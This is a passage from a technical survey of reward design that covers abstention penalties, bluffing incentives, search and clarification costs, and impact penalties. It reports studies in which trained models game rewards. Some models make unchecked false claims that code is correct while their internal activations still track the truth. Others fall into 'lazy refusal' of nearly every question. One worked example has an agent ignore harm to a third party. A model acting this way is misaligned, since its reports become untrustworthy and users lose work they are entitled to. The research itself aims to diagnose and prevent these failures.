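|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 49% | 52.5% |
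| 1 | 0.38 | 38% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 7% | 99.995% |

The agent is almost risk-neutral at a scale of 0.1 but refuses nearly every risk at a scale of 10, although the ratio of penalty to reward is the same. This happens because α is fixed and measured per unit of reward, so multiplying all rewards by k has the same effect as multiplying α by k. Dividing α by k therefore restores the original behavior.

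Constant relative risk aversion removes this dependence on scale, but only if the agent's existing holdings grow in proportion to the stakes. With the utility function u(x) = √x, an even chance of R or nothing is worth R/4 for any R if the agent starts with nothing. If the agent instead holds a fixed 100 units, the same gamble is worth about 50% of R when R = 1 and 37% when R = 1,000. Language models choosing between gambles in a prompt may not follow either pattern.

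Rescaling rewards can also affect what a model learns from a risk-neutral objective. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one model to follow many thresholds, with each threshold p stated in the prompt. Wrong answers received a penalty of p/(1 − p), which is 9 at p = 0.9, so examples with high thresholds can dominate the updates. Multiplying all rewards for a given p by 1 − p keeps the penalty below 1 without changing the threshold. But using these smaller rewards from the start made it harder for the model to learn when to abstain, so the researchers began with the original rewards and gradually shifted to the smaller ones.

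As the threshold p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the resulting model abstained rose from 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, short of the 90% it was supposed to reach.

### Training models to abstain

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of a small Qwen model, each with a different penalty for wrong answers, to solve logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. Wrong answers fell below 1% with a penalty of 10, and with a penalty of 20 the model abstained on every puzzle.

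A model could do better than total abstention under that penalty. Scored with a penalty of 20, the model trained at λ = 10 averaged 0.559 per puzzle, while a model that always abstains gets 0. The λ = 20 model therefore failed to learn a better policy that a copy of the same base model had found under a milder penalty. The λ = 10 model also came close to total abstention. It abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only 10% by step 300.

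On competition mathematics, the effect was more gradual. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from nearly zero to 34%. If both models were scored with a penalty of 10, the one trained without a penalty would average about −0.25 per problem, and the one trained with that penalty would average about 0.35.

Designers can also vary the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this while training two models, IBM's Granite with 2 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *a*, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the probability of being correct exceeded (1 + *a*)/2.

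| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite correct | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The top row is what Chow's rule predicts. Each question had four possible answers, so the most likely one always had at least a 25% chance of being right, and abstaining was never better than answering.

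Before training, and without an "I don't know" option, Qwen answered 67.5% of questions correctly and 32.5% wrongly. With an abstention reward of 0.3, its wrong answers fell to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, to 48.0%. The trade was worthwhile under these rewards. When Qwen answered, it was right 82% of the time, well above the threshold for answering.

Granite went from never abstaining to always abstaining over the same range. Always abstaining was close to the best Granite could do. It earned 0.3 per question, while answering everything with its original accuracy of 46.8% would have lost 0.06. The version of Granite trained with an abstention reward of 0 would have earned about 0.32 under the higher reward, but with only about 100 test questions, the difference between 0.32 and 0.3 is too small to show that training had failed.

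On open-ended mathematics, by contrast, Granite did not learn to abstain through reinforcement learning alone, with an abstention reward of −0.25. Before training, it abstained on only 0.03% of problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. The same exploration problem kept the simulated arm from learning to press buttons. After Jha and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know", reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5 led it to abstain on 39% of problems.

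Abstaining can be the risky choice if the reward penalizes it. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on answerable questions and questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0 and an abstention incurred a penalty. The researchers compared three sizes of this penalty. On an unanswerable question, answering earned 0 and abstaining earned 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explained what was missing.

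| Penalty for abstaining on an answerable question | Correct on answerable | Abstained on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

If the model knew a question was answerable, guessing would never score worse than abstaining, even with no penalty for abstaining. The penalty matters because the model is often unsure whether a question is answerable. Without the penalty, the model loses little expected score by abstaining when its answer would probably be wrong, and it abstained on more than a third of the answerable questions. A penalty of 0.5 made it less cautious on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

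With the penalty raised to 1, abstention fell slightly further on answerable questions but rose by 4 points on unanswerable ones, although the higher penalty should have reduced it on both. The model may have become better at telling the two kinds apart, or the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

### When a false claim is the safe option

In these experiments, the safe reply was to admit ignorance. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards under which the safe reply can be a false claim. In one task, a model reads a short Python function and decides whether it is correct. To report a bug, the model must supply a counterexample (an input on which the function fails), which a program then checks. A valid counterexample earns r and an invalid one earns nothing. Calling the function correct earns b without any check, because tests can't prove that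 a function has no bugs.

On a buggy function, calling it correct is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's rate of producing valid counterexamples. The attempt is worth more on average when pr > b, or

pr/b > 1.

This is Chow's rule with bluffing in place of abstaining. The ordinary abstention reward also fits this form. Adding λ to every payoff gives λ for abstaining, 1 + λ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The condition then becomes p(1 + λ)/λ > 1, or p > λ/(1 + λ).

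Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before training and then trained models at payoff ratios above and below 1. Besides the code task, they used grade-school math problems with the option to abstain, and logic problems in Datalog, a language of facts and rules. In the Datalog task, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from the facts. Answering yes earned b even without a valid proof, while answering no earned r only if the model correctly listed everything that did follow. The researchers counted a run as collapsed if it ended with at most 20% honest verdicts on the problems where bluffing was possible, and as surviving if it ended with at least 60%. In the math task, they counted any attempted answer as honest.

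No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Two code models, with 3.8 billion and about 3 billion parameters, collapsed at a ratio of 0.95 and survived at 2. On Datalog problems that needed three levels of reasoning, the model collapsed at 0.80 and survived at 1.07. The prediction used only p and the two payoffs, with no constants fitted to the results. It was less accurate just below 1, where some runs survived although bluffing initially had the higher expected payoff, including all four runs at 0.95 on two-level Datalog problems.

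### The race between bluffing and improving

Bottman and Oblomkov argue that honest attempts survived in these cases because they improved before they could disappear. They trained with GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average. When pr/b is below 1, bluffs score better on average, so honest attempts become rarer. But the checker rewards attempts only when they are valid, so the remaining attempts get better. If p rises enough to push pr/b above 1 while honest attempts are still common, they score better than bluffs on average and recover. If they disappear first, the collapse is probably permanent.

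To test this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that paid r for an attempt with probability p, whether or not the attempt was valid. The lottery had the same average payoff as the checker at the start of training but did not reward improvement. At a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the checker became less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Their rate of valid attempts had risen from 77% to about 87%, which put the ratio at 1.06 or 1.07. Every matching model trained with the lottery collapsed.

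Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the models trained with the checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. All nine models trained with the lottery collapsed. Because the initial payoffs were the same, this is strong evidence that improvement during training matters.

The researchers also simulated the race to predict the outcomes of new runs. For the harder Datalog problems at a ratio of 0.92, the simulation gave each model trained with the checker a 4–13% chance of surviving and predicted that every model trained with the lottery would collapse. None of the three models trained with the checker survived, and all three trained with the lottery collapsed. The race may also explain why abstention in Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle models was temporary under a penalty of 10 but permanent under a penalty of 20.

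A collapsed model's internal activations can still indicate the correct answer. Before training the model on the easier Datalog problems, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to its activations to predict whether a statement followed from the facts. After collapse, the same classifier still ranked a statement that followed above one that didn't 92–99% of the time, although the model now labeled almost every statement as following.

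### An early dip and a ceiling

Even with a ratio above 1, a model may become less honest before it recovers. Half of the functions in the code task were correct, and "correct" was the right verdict on them. Training pushed the model toward that verdict, and the push carried over to buggy functions because the same parameters produce both verdicts. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest when

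p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate of honest attempts, weighted toward problems on which the model still gives both verdicts. κ measures the pull from problems where the unchecked verdict is right. As the model settles on the right verdict for those problems, κ shrinks and the condition approaches the simpler one.

For the code models, 1 + κ was initially about 2.1 in terms of pr/b. At a pr/b ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy functions that one model identified fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps, then rose to 39% by step 100. When the researchers trained the same model only on buggy functions, the drop did not occur. The model reported a bug in every buggy function by step 20, and in every correct function as well by step 30.

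If r is large enough, the model starts to make the opposite error and reports bugs that aren't there, because the incentive to report bugs outweighs the opposing effect of correct functions. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements on the untrained models that this would happen above a ratio of about 2.2. The table shows the results for one code model as r increased and b stayed at 0.3. The last column averages the two accuracy figures.

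| r | pr/b | Buggy functions identified | Correct functions called correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 69% |

With the largest reward, the model found the most bugs but was less accurate overall than before training. The other code model also had its best average at a ratio of 2. Each setting was run only once, and no ratio between 2 and 3 was tested, so the exact ceiling is unknown.

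Some of the false bug reports may also be optimal under the reward. If a model assigns probability z to a function being buggy, reporting a bug earns zpr on average, and calling the function correct earns b. Reporting a bug earns more on average when z exceeds b/(pr), which is one half at a ratio of 2 and one third at a ratio of 3. An uncertain, risk-neutral model would therefore report more bugs as r grew, even if its verdicts on different functions did not influence one another. The experiment does not separate this effect from the one Bottman and Oblomkov propose.

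### Generous, then cut

Because of this race, it may be possible to train at a payoff ratio that would otherwise cause a collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a generous r under the checker, which raises p, and reducing r once p is high enough to keep the ratio above 1.

A model was trained on the easier Datalog problems for 100 steps at a ratio of 3. The reward r was then reduced to a level that would have given the model a ratio of 0.95 before training. Its success rate had since risen to 0.866, so its actual ratio was 1.06. It stayed at least 89% honest for the next 100 steps. Models trained at the lower reward from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering.

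The benefit was larger on the harder problems, where the generous phase rewarded only valid proofs and lists and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. In three subsequent runs at the lower reward, the model stayed at least 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82% honest. Three runs at the same reward without the generous phase ended between 20% and 47% honest. All three successful runs started from the same generously trained model, so it is unclear how reliably the first phase works. The study used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and most runs lasted at most 200 training steps.

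### Why trained models depart from Chow's rule

Chow's rule compares the probability of being right on a particular question with a threshold. A reward encourages the model to make that comparison, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the reward does not ensure that the model can estimate the probability accurately. Training also changes behavior on many questions at once, so penalties on hard questions can make the model abstain on easy ones.

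In Bottman and Oblomkov's math experiment, the model answered 70.1% of the training problems correctly when it tried, so the break-even penalty was 2.34. With a penalty of 2.9, it still answered 94% of new problems because its accuracy soon rose above the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile. With a penalty of 9.4, that threshold was 90%, and the model abstained on at least 99% of problems in both runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Under Chow's rule, it would have kept answering those problems.

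*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure called the "abstention trap". The researchers trained models on factual questions with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In GRPO, a reply's advantage measures how much better it scored than its group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always have a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely.

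Learning to abstain is right for a question the model can't answer. But early in training, these groups outnumbered the other groups that influenced abstention, and the model began to abstain on questions it could answer too. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on every question. All the replies in a group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can worsen the problem by erasing the size of the penalty when answers are rare, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

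KARL changes the reward according to whether any reply in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers lose 1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions instead use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain widely. The table shows the results on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. The last column subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which gives the average score under the original rewards, in points per 100 questions.

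| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, fixed rewards | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, prompt only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, fixed rewards | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

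For Llama, KARL produced more correct answers and a higher score than the fixed rewards, so the fixed rewards had made Llama abstain too much even when scored by those same rewards. For Qwen, KARL more than doubled the number of correct answers but lowered the score, because wrong answers increased even more.

KARL's rewards also set a lower threshold for answering. If a model samples eight replies to a question and seven of them are attempts to answer it, KARL's main reward favors answering in the eighth when the chance of being right is above about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed rewards. The threshold is lower because a single correct answer anywhere in the group turns the reward for abstaining into a penalty. Some of KARL's extra answers therefore come from a greater tolerance for error, and the rest from escaping the trap.

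## Information seeking: when it pays to look, search or ask

In the abstention experiments, a model that was unsure of its answer could give it anyway or decline. Many agents can also find out more before they act. A robot can take a measurement, a language model can search the web, and either can ask a person. These steps cost something, and how much an agent should spend on them depends on the reward at stake.

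### The value of a look

Suppose one of two options pays R and the other pays nothing, and both are equally likely to be the good one. An agent that picks at random earns R/2 on average. It can also look first, at a cost of c, and the look identifies the right option with probability q. An agent that follows the look earns qR − c on average, so looking pays when

(q − 1/2)R > c.

The left-hand side is the value of information, the gain in expected reward from learning something before acting. With q = 0.9 and c = 1, the agent should look only if R is above 2.5.

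Information has value only if it can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent believes that one of two options is right with probability p, where p is at least 1/2, and a look identifies the right option with probability q. Following the look instead of this belief adds (q − p)R to the expected reward, where R is the reward for a correct choice. If p is greater than q, a single look is worth nothing, however large the reward. For example, if p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, a look that points to the other option lowers the agent's confidence in its first choice only to 68%, so the agent keeps that choice. Because p is the agent's own estimate, an overconfident agent skips looks that would have helped it.

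### Repeated looks

Now suppose the agent can look as often as it likes, and each look is independent and 90% reliable. If the two options start out equally likely, a second look has no value by itself. If it agrees with the first, the agent keeps its choice, and if it disagrees, the options are equally likely again and switching gains nothing. But a third look can break the tie, so the second can be worth taking as part of a longer search. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) warn in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that agents stop too early for this reason when they consider only the next observation.

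The best rule is to keep looking until one option leads by a set number of looks, d. The agent then picks the right option with probability

q^d / (q^d + (1 − q)^d).

With a cost of 1 per look, the best lead depends on the reward as follows:

| Reward | Best rule | Average looks | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Guess | 0 | 50% |
| 2.5 to 16.4 | Look once | 1 | 90% |
| 16.4 to 120 | Look until one option leads by 2 | 2.4 | 98.8% |
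| 120 to 1,034 | Look until one option leads by 3 | 3.7 | 99.86% |

The reward must grow about seven- to ninefold for each increase in the required lead. The amount of evidence therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the reward-to-cost ratio, as effort did in the earlier formula.

### Waiting for a clearer signal

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Neural Evidence Representations for Time-Adaptive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, trained an agent to work out which command a person intends from electrical activity at the scalp. Every quarter of a second, the agent either outputs its best guess or waits for more signal. Waiting subtracts 0.03 from its reward, a correct output adds 0.6 and a wrong one subtracts 0.4. Because right and wrong outputs differ by 1 point, one more wait increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of being right by more than 3 percentage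 points.

In a live test, ten people each chose among six flickering targets. The adaptive system was right 90.3% of the time after an average of 1.8 seconds. The same decoder was right 91.7% of the time with a fixed wait of 3 seconds and 70.3% with a fixed wait of 1.5 seconds. The adaptive system came close to the accuracy of the 3-second wait because it could wait longer when signals were unclear.

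Cao and colleagues also tried 125 combinations of the three rewards on recorded data. The gain in accuracy needed to justify one more wait ranged from 0.5 to 12.5 percentage points across these combinations. On one dataset, performance stayed between 129.6 and 136.0 bits per minute, a measure that combines accuracy and speed.

Despite this stability, the agent may have behaved differently under different rewards. Each reported figure is an average over five values of one of the rewards, which can hide extreme cases. An agent can also become faster and less accurate while its rate barely changes. On another dataset, for example, two decoders had similar rates of 121 and 128 bits per minute, but one was right 86% of the time after 1.45 seconds and the other 80% of the time after 1.19 seconds. Designers can set these rewards loosely if they care only about bits per minute, but they can't rely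 on this result if they need a particular accuracy.

### Paying to observe the environment

Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, charged agents for observing their surroundings. In CartPole, a standard test, the agent balanced a pole on a moving cart and earned a reward of 1 for each step, up to 200 steps. At every step, it chose whether to take a new measurement or receive the last one again, marked as out of date.

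When measurements were free, the agent took one at every step. When each measurement took 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 points off its score, it measured at every other step and still kept the pole up for all 200 steps. Its median best scores were about 190, 180 and 170, which match 200 points minus the deductions for 100 measurements.

The value of information explains why tripling the charge made no difference. Half of the measurements added nothing to the agent's performance, so any positive charge made them not worth taking. The other half kept the agent from dropping the pole and losing the reward for every remaining step. Even at a charge of 1, an agent that measured at every other step would keep 100 points.

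The number of measurements an agent needs also depends on its memory. The standard agent could not go two steps in a row without a measurement. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, needed only a few measurements per episode at a charge of 0.3. But its results varied widely between runs on harder tasks.

In Lunar Lander, where the agent steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, the standard agent measured at every step early in the episode, at every other step in the middle, and not at all near the ground. This cut its measurements by nearly half. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm above a line, it measured more often as it approached the goal, because its choice of action mattered more there.

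### Charging language models for searches

A penalty for searching should remove searches that add little and keep those that change the answer. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TAR* on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions about images and can search by text or image. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a fixed penalty for each search. The table shows the results on 4,236 test questions.

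| Charge per search | Questions on which the model searched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 53.3% |
| 0.01 | 46.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.10 | 43.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.15 | 40.1% | 48.7% |

Even the smallest charge, 0.01 per search, cut the share of questions with a search by more than half. Searching less at this charge lowered the overall reward, because accuracy fell by 0.039. The model trained without a charge averaged 1.64 searches per question, which would have reduced its reward by only 0.016 at that rate. At a charge of 0.15, searching less was worthwhile. If every search were charged at that rate, the model trained with the charge would average a reward of about 0.41 per question, compared with about 0.29 for the model trained without one.

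Xu and colleagues trace the problem to GRPO's group normalization. Suppose all eight sampled answers to a question are correct, and four used one search and four used none. Their rewards then differ only by the search penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the answers that used a search about one unit below average, whether the penalty was 0.01 or 0.15. In such groups, reducing the penalty hardly weakens the pressure against searching.

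Their own method, TAR, penalizes a search only if it seems to have contributed little. After a correct answer, the model calculates how likely it would have been to write the same words without the search results and its intermediate reasoning. If removing them barely lowers that likelihood, the reward for the answer is reduced by up to 0.15. The resulting model searched on 79.0% of questions with an accuracy of 53.2%, almost the same as without a search penalty.

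On 836 questions, the TAR model skipped a search that the model with no search penalty made. The TAR model answered 73.4% of these correctly, compared with 73.9% for the model with no penalty, so those searches were nearly useless. On another 1,645 questions, the model with a penalty of 0.15 per search skipped a search that the TAR model made. It answered 49.8% of these correctly, compared with 58.0% for the TAR model, so many of the skipped searches were probably needed.

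TAR's test for a useful search wrongly classes many helpful searches as weak. When Xu and colleagues removed the search results and reasoning from answers that TAR would have penalized, accuracy fell by 55 to 60 percentage points on average. Even so, the trained model lost little accuracy overall.

### Needed and wasted translations

The distinction is even clearer in *Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks in 22 languages and let it call a much larger model for translations, up to twice per task. The smaller model already handled high-resource languages, which have plenty of text online, but often failed to understand low-resource ones. A flat penalty subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each call, while a conditional penalty applied only when enough of the model's sampled answers to the same question were correct without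 a translation.

Each cell gives the share of correct answers, followed by tool use as a percentage of the maximum.

| Task | No charge | Flat charge | Conditional charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, high-resource | 82.3% / 77.2% | 82.0% / 0.3% | 80.7% / 19.7% |
| Multiple choice, low-resource | 76.0% / 66.2% | 48.7% / 1.4% | 74.5% / 47.5% |
| Mathematics, high-resource | 64.3% / 87.7% | 65.7% / 1.3% | 65.3% / 26.8% |
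| Mathematics, low-resource | 62.8% / 92.7% | 51.5% / 27.8% | 61.2% / 55.6% |

In high-resource languages, the flat penalty eliminated almost all translation calls with no loss of accuracy, so the model had not needed them. In low-resource languages, it also eliminated calls that the model did need. On the multiple-choice questions, translation raised accuracy by 27 points, while the penalty for two calls on every question would have been only 20. An agent that maximized its reward would have kept translating. Changing the size of the penalty did not solve the problem, and tool use fell to about the same level at every size.

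Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses. When the model doesn't understand a question, it sometimes answers correctly without a translation. That answer scores better than a correct answer with a translation, so training discourages using the tool, and the model has fewer chances to benefit from it. The conditional penalty applies only when the model gives several correct answers without the tool, so one lucky guess doesn't trigger it.

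Other designs also try to exempt useful calls. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes every search on questions that the model can answer without one, and only searches beyond the minimum needed on questions that require searching. *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest calls that have produced a good answer to each question and penalizes any calls beyond that number. One lucky answer could set this limit too low, as with the record lengths in *ExpThink*. In *RetroAgent*, a complete route earns 1 and a failed attempt earns −1, so the first call beyond the free allowance is worth its 0.02 penalty if it raises the chance of success by more than 1 percentage point.

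*LexiHorizon* (2026) instead gives a bonus for tool calls, because its agent may need to try many search terms before finding the right document. Each call adds 0.5% to the reward for accuracy, up to 15% after 30 calls. An answer that earns nothing for accuracy gets no bonus, so the agent can't earn reward from calls alone. It can still gain from unnecessary calls on questions it answers correctly.

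### When refusing is easier than searching

A search agent can also avoid the work of searching by refusing to answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for refusing.

A model trained with a refusal reward of only 0.05 learned to refuse 99.9% of questions. Under Chow's rule, it should have answered whenever its chance of being right exceeded 5%. The same model trained with no reward for refusing was right 49% of the time, so refusing everything gave up about 90% of the available reward. Zhang and colleagues call this "lazy refusal". An untrained model learns to refuse before it learns to search, because refusing takes one short reply and a successful search takes several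 correct steps.

The collapse didn't occur when the model first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searching. Larger refusal rewards then made it more cautious:

| Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Set for each question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

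In the last row, the refusal reward is 1 − p^0.2, where p is the model's earlier success rate on that question. Training also adjusts this reward if the model refuses too often or too rarely. Before that adjustment, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when p is above about 25%, close to the 20% threshold set by a fixed reward of 0.2. Yet the model lost only 2 points of accuracy, compared with 6 under the fixed reward. Refusing earns very little on questions the model usually gets right, so the model has less reason to refuse them.

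### Asking the user a question

When a request is ambiguous, the missing information may be in the user's head. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant to maximize

accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the answer),

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant should ask a question if the reply would raise its expected accuracy by more than α. One of their examples is "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could refer to the men's or the women's team. If both meanings are equally likely and a wrong guess scores 0, an assistant that knows both answers gains 50 points by asking. It should therefore ask if α is below 50. It could also give both answers, which is better than guessing if the extra words cost less than 50 and better than asking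 if they cost less than α.

Berant and colleagues stated the costs α and β in the prompt, but untrained models did not adapt to them, even when told to reason about them. After training on conversations that earned high rewards under many different costs, the assistant adapted to them, including values it had not seen in training.

Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, set a budget for questions instead of a fixed charge. Their 7-billion-parameter coding model received programming tasks with ambiguous, contradictory or missing instructions. During training, the charge per question rose when the model exceeded its budget and fell when it stayed below. They trained two models at each of the budgets in this table:

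| Budget per task | Questions asked | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
| 1.0 | about 0.86 | 76.4% and 77.8% |

With a budget of 0.5, the model asked about half as many questions as before training, and its results did not change significantly. But training also improved the model's code, so this comparison understates the value of the questions it stopped asking. Models with a budget of 0.5 passed about 7 percentage points fewer test cases than those with a budget of 1.0. Models with budgets of 0 and 0.25 did worse than the untrained model, while budgets above 1.0 brought no further gain.

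*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards the assistant directly for asking useful questions. The reward is higher if the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely according to a separate, fixed model. This can also reward questions that don't affect the outcome. For example, if a reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer from 90% to 99%, the assistant gets some reward for the question even if it would have given that answer anyway.

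### Paying to consult a human

Sometimes only a person can tell an agent how well it did. In active reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward for an action only if it pays a query cost, such as the price of a person's time. Rewards it doesn't see still count toward its return.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial comparing two cheap treatments. Doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient, and after 200 patients the difference between the treatments looks tiny. Suppose one more evaluation has a 1% chance of leading doctors to switch to a treatment worth £100 more per patient. The evaluation is then worth an expected £1 per future patient, so it pays only if there are more than 5,000 future patients. An agent whose reward covers only the patients in the trial would stop testing much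 sooner.

In simple problems with a fixed number of rounds, Krueger and colleagues note that the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. Each round leaves fewer future choices that new information could improve. They also proposed a rule for how often to query each action in each state:

number of queries = k × (episodes remaining) × (value of information) / (query cost),

where k sets the agent's eagerness to ask. Under this rule, multiplying all rewards by ten while the query cost stays fixed leads to ten times as many queries. In one test, agents that used the rule earned higher rewards but spent so much on queries that they did worse overall. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller k might help.

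Under this rule, the agent also skips queries that can't affect a decision. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so an agent gains nothing from a query about how good that position is.

Some agents never ask, even when asking would earn them more reward overall. Schulze and Evans point out that taking an action with a query always gives less immediate reward than taking the same action without one. A standard algorithm that learns a separate value for each choice therefore learns to avoid queries, because it doesn't account for the better decisions they make possible later.

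An agent can also decline to ask because someone else would bear most of the loss from its mistake. In a variant of the earlier example with two equally likely options, the right one earns the agent 2. The wrong one earns it nothing and causes another person to lose 1,000, which is not part of the agent's reward. A human adviser identifies the right option 90% of the time and charges 1. Asking would raise the agent's expected reward by (0.9 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.8, which is less than the fee, so the agent guesses, even though asking would have reduced the other person's expected loss by 400.

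The agent would ask if its reward were above 2.5 or the adviser's charge were below 0.8. But it would still ignore the other person's loss, and a higher charge could make it stop asking. If the designer subtracts the loss of 1,000 from the agent's reward, a right choice is worth 1,002 more to the agent than a wrong one, and asking is worthwhile at any charge up to about 400.

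## Side effects: how task reward trades against an impact penalty

In the paid adviser example, the agent asked for advice once the designer subtracted the other person's loss from its reward. But a designer can subtract only losses they have thought of. A factory robot might spill paint, break a conveyor belt or injure a worker, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. Some designers therefore add an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward when it changes the world in ways the task does not require. How much damage the agent accepts then depends on the size of the task reward relative to this penalty.

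### What the penalty measures

Most proposals share one form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write roughly as

task reward − λ × (deviation from a baseline).

Here λ is the penalty coefficient. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent followed some default behavior, usually doing nothing. The deviation measures how far the actual state is from the baseline.

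The simplest baseline is the starting state, but this penalizes the agent for changes the agent did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. An inaction baseline uses the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. A stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

There are several ways to measure the deviation. Counting changed objects gives the same result whether a box is moved across a room or wedged in a corner, although only the first is easy to undo. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed relative reachability, which measures how much harder it is to reach other states from the current state than from the baseline. *All's Well That Ends Well* studies distance-impact penalties, which use a measure of distance between states, and proves that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. An agent that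 moves a crate aside and later puts it back therefore incurs no penalty for the detour.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reasoned that breaking equipment or spilling paint interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer should have specified.

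The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected discounted return the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The method then uses three formulas:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

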